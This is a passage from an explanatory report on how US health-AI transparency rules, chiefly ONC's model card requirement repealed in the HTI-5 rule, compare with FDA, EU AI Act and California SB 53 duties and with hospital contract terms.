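The card would probably have helped more with the cost-based risk score, if a record vendor had supplied that score in a certified product. The developer would have had to describe the score's output. A careful buyer would have spotted the flaw from the description "predicted spending next year", but not from a vaguer phrase such as "health risk".

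Many health systems train version 2 on their own patients' data, so Epic's card could describe the shared design but not how well each local copy worked. Hospitals could add their own test results to the card, but those additions stayed inside the hospital.

The duty to update cards was the closest the rule came to a warning system. When one hospital reported a fault, the vendor decided whether it counted as a known risk. If it did, the vendor had to add it to the card that all its customers could see, but other hospitals would have had to reread the card to learn about the fault.

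### The repeal

HHS announced the proposed repeal on December 22, 2025, as part of a wider deregulatory rule called HTI-5. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposes removing 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revising seven. One revision would "fully remove" the model card requirements from the decision support criterion. The public could comment until February 27, 2026.

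ONC released the final rule on October 26, 2026. It removes only 14 criteria (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). ONC therefore dropped a large part of its plan, but it still repealed the model card requirement.

*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists three deletions: the duty to support and show source attributes, the risk management requirements, and the duty to keep both up to date. The repeal covers the published risk summaries as well as the cards, so outsiders lose the only part of the disclosures they could read.

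The final rule appeared in the Federal Register on October 28 and takes effect on December 28, except for three amendments that take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a Government Accountability Office report to Congress. In early December 2026, the old requirements are still in force, but vendors have little reason to improve cards that will soon be optional.

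### The case for repeal

California Department of Justice (2026), a letter opposing ONC's proposal, summarized ONC's four reasons for removing the model card requirement. ONC said that most clinicians lack the time or training to use the cards and that the expected benefits had not appeared. It also said that oversight was inconsistent because other technology companies working in health care did not have to provide cards, and that removing the requirement would encourage innovation by reducing the burden on vendors. ONC added that it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened or changed a source attribute.

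ONC gave similar reasons in the final rule, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The agency said that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also argued that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

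The argument about inconsistent oversight has some merit, because a health record vendor had to prepare a card for its sepsis model but a company selling a competing model directly to hospitals did not. Hospitals would gain more if both companies had to prepare cards than if neither did, but ONC's certification program covers only companies that seek certification.

The cost argument is hard to assess because HHS's published savings total covers the whole rule, including the 14 criteria that ONC removed and the other six that it revised. The total does not show how much vendors spent on model cards. HHS expects savings of $108.1 million a year, which it values at $1.55 billion today by assuming they continue forever and discounting them at 7%. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, welcomed several of the changes without mentioning the cards.

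### The case against repeal

California's attorney general argued in a letter that hospitals needed more information from vendors. In an inquiry into health care algorithms that began in August 2022, the office found that many hospitals relied on their vendors' assurances that tools were ethical and unbiased, and generally could not see how the vendors had built the models. Some hospitals had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias. The attorney general concluded that if the model cards were hard to use, ONC should improve them.

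It also cited a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, the standards group that later published monitoring guidance with the Joint Commission. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. The coalition then introduced its own model cards at 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente.

This is better evidence that hospitals want information than that they used ONC's cards. The California inquiry began more than two years before the cards became mandatory. The survey's respondents belonged to an organization devoted to responsible AI, and some worked for technology companies. The coalition's cards show that hospitals see some value in a card but can sometimes get one without a federal rule.

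ONC's evidence was also weak. Hospital committees have no reason to announce that they read a card before buying a tool, so one would expect a lack of public evidence even if many committees did. Record software normally logs what users open, so vendors could presumably have counted how often staff opened the cards. Counts from even a few vendors would have been more informative than either side's argument.

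The count would also need to include the teams that buy and oversee software. Most public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic, and some pointed out that these teams were the cards' main readers, not clinicians treating a patient. A committee might read a card only once a year and still use it to reject a bad model. ONC acknowledged that transparency had value but removed the requirement anyway.

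The proposal came less than a year after vendors had to comply, which left little time to judge the rule's benefits, especially since hospitals often plan major software purchases well in advance. But the sepsis example suggests that the cards would not have revealed some serious flaws even to careful readers. The best argument for keeping the rule was probably that it could be the basis for a better one, which would have required vendors to disclose the definition of the outcome, the full list of inputs and the timing rule behind every accuracy figure.

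### Where the FDA comes in

The FDA regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support. To qualify, software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
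- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The last condition is the hardest for a sepsis alert to meet. A nurse who sees a score of 37 can look at the patient's laboratory results, but can't easily work out how hundreds of decision trees combined them, and has little time to try. In guidance from 2022, the FDA's examples of devices included software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and raises an alarm.

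The agency made that guidance more permissive in January 2026. For instance, it said it would generally not enforce device requirements against software that offers only one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. The agency still treats urgent decisions as a problem, because a clinician may not have time to review the basis for the advice.

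FDA guidance describes how the agency interprets the law and does not itself bind vendors. Epic released both versions of its sepsis model without FDA clearance, but the FDA authorized Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore in April 2024 and cleared another company's sepsis monitor in May 2026. Hospitals can therefore choose between sepsis tools that the FDA has reviewed and ones it has not.

Device status brings review and reporting requirements that model cards did not. The FDA reviews evidence before the product goes on sale and usually publishes a summary. A manufacturer that makes a significant change may need a new review, unless the FDA has approved a plan for such changes in advance. Manufacturers and hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device, and manufacturers also have to report certain malfunctions. The FDA puts many of these reports in a public database.

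Even so, FDA regulation is a poor substitute for the cards across the whole market, because many tools built into record software fall outside device review, as Nonalgorithmic notes. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. Such a framework would help hospitals that have the staff to build models, but most hospitals buy theirs.

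ONC's other answer is the federal discrimination rule, which places duties on hospitals and insurers instead of vendors. They must make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The model card listed which of these inputs a tool used. After December 28, hospitals will still have these duties but may have to ask vendors for that information. Because the rule focuses on inputs, it can also miss racial bias in tools that do not use race, such as the cost-based risk score.

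### Duties on makers of general-purpose models

Neither the model cards nor the FDA's rules were designed for a language model that a hospital uses for many tasks. Two newer laws place duties on the companies that make such models, but they require different information and mainly address dangers larger than a bad clinical note.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build products on those models, such as a firm that sells note-writing software. Older models have a transition period, and makers of open-source models are mostly exempt. The documentation must cover the model's intended tasks, its license and release date, the inputs it accepts and the outputs it produces, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. It doesn't have to include the model's accuracy on medical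 tasks or a record of faults that other customers have found.

The act sets stricter duties for models that pose what it calls systemic risk, which it presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The maker of such a model must report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health.

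California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. They must publish a report when they release a new model or substantially change an old one. The report includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

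SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include stolen model weights or a loss of control that injures someone. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

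Neither law would have helped much in the cases described earlier. Whisper's invented sentences would not have met California's definition of an incident, even if they had appeared at every hospital using the tool. The European law would have required a report only if the harm was serious and the model was above the higher tier's threshold. The 2025 faults at Anthropic made answers worse without changing the model, so a report issued at the model's release could not have described them.

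### Would one hospital learn of a fault at another?

Suppose a hospital discovers that its sepsis model misses patients whose blood counts arrive late. The table shows who would hear about it under each set of rules.

| Rule | Who learns of the fault | Could another hospital find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards, until December 28, 2026 | The vendor's customers, if the vendor adds it to the card | Yes, by rereading the card |
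| FDA device reports | The manufacturer, the FDA and often the public | Yes, if the tool is a regulated device and somebody links it to serious harm or a malfunction |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office, for serious incidents involving the largest general-purpose models | Not directly |
| SB 53 | California's emergency office, for critical safety incidents | Only from anonymized yearly summaries, which start in 2027 |

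The last two rows would not cover the sepsis fault, because a sepsis score is not a general-purpose model. FDA reporting is the most promising route, but it depends on someone recognizing that the software contributed to the harm. Staff rarely have reason to blame an alert that never appeared, so a hospital might investigate a death from sepsis and conclude that the infection progressed unusually fast.

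An older certification condition under the Cures Act generally prohibits vendors of certified software from restricting what customers say about matters such as its usability, its security or their experience of using it. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final HTI-5 rule, does not list this condition among those it revises. A hospital can therefore warn others about a certified product, but no one is required to pass the warning on.

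### What contracts can demand

After the repeal, a hospital can still make a model card a condition of purchase. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* points out that contracts and market demand may lead vendors to keep features that certification no longer requires. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and require them again with every update.

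That is a good start, but a contract that only copies the old rule would have the same gaps. The failures at other institutions suggest some more useful terms.

| Contract term | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| The outcome's definition, all inputs, and which scores each accuracy figure counts | Version 1's billing codes, antibiotic orders and late alerts |
| Notice before any change to the model, its standing instructions or its default settings | The GPT-4o update and the Claude Code changes |
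| Time to test a new version, with the option to stay on or return to the old one | Updates that reach every customer at once |
| Every score with its time, in a form that the hospital can export | The difficulty of pooling data between hospitals |
| Access to original recordings for a limited period | Invented text in notes after the audio is gone |
| Prompt notice of faults that other customers report | Hospitals that each see only a few bad cases |

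If the contract term about other customers' faults covers only confirmed faults, a vendor could wait until it had confirmed one, which took Anthropic's engineers weeks in 2025. A contract could instead require notice when, say, three customers report a similar problem within a month, whether or not the vendor has found the cause. This would produce some false alarms, but a short warning marked "unconfirmed" takes little effort to send, and a hospital could respond by checking a few records.

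A buyer also has to use the information it receives. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, for example, AI vendors help decide in advance whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. In the pilot's first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the approval rate to 84%. The reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not.

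Medicare could find these problems because it kept records of each stage. But Nonalgorithmic reports that Medicare did not announce its demands, and that the public learned of them only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. A private hospital that detects a fault through its contract may also stay quiet, especially if it fears lawsuits from patients. A right to receive warnings does little for customers unless they also agree to report problems.

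The other difficulty is bargaining power. A small hospital that can't afford to switch record vendors can't credibly threaten to leave, and it may lack a lawyer who knows what to ask for. The hospitals least able to test their models are therefore likely to get the weakest contracts.

Large health systems could reduce this gap by negotiating terms that apply to every customer. Once a vendor has prepared a list of inputs or a fault notice for one hospital, it can send the same document to 500 others at almost no extra cost. Smaller hospitals could negotiate together, for example through the purchasing groups that many already use to buy supplies.
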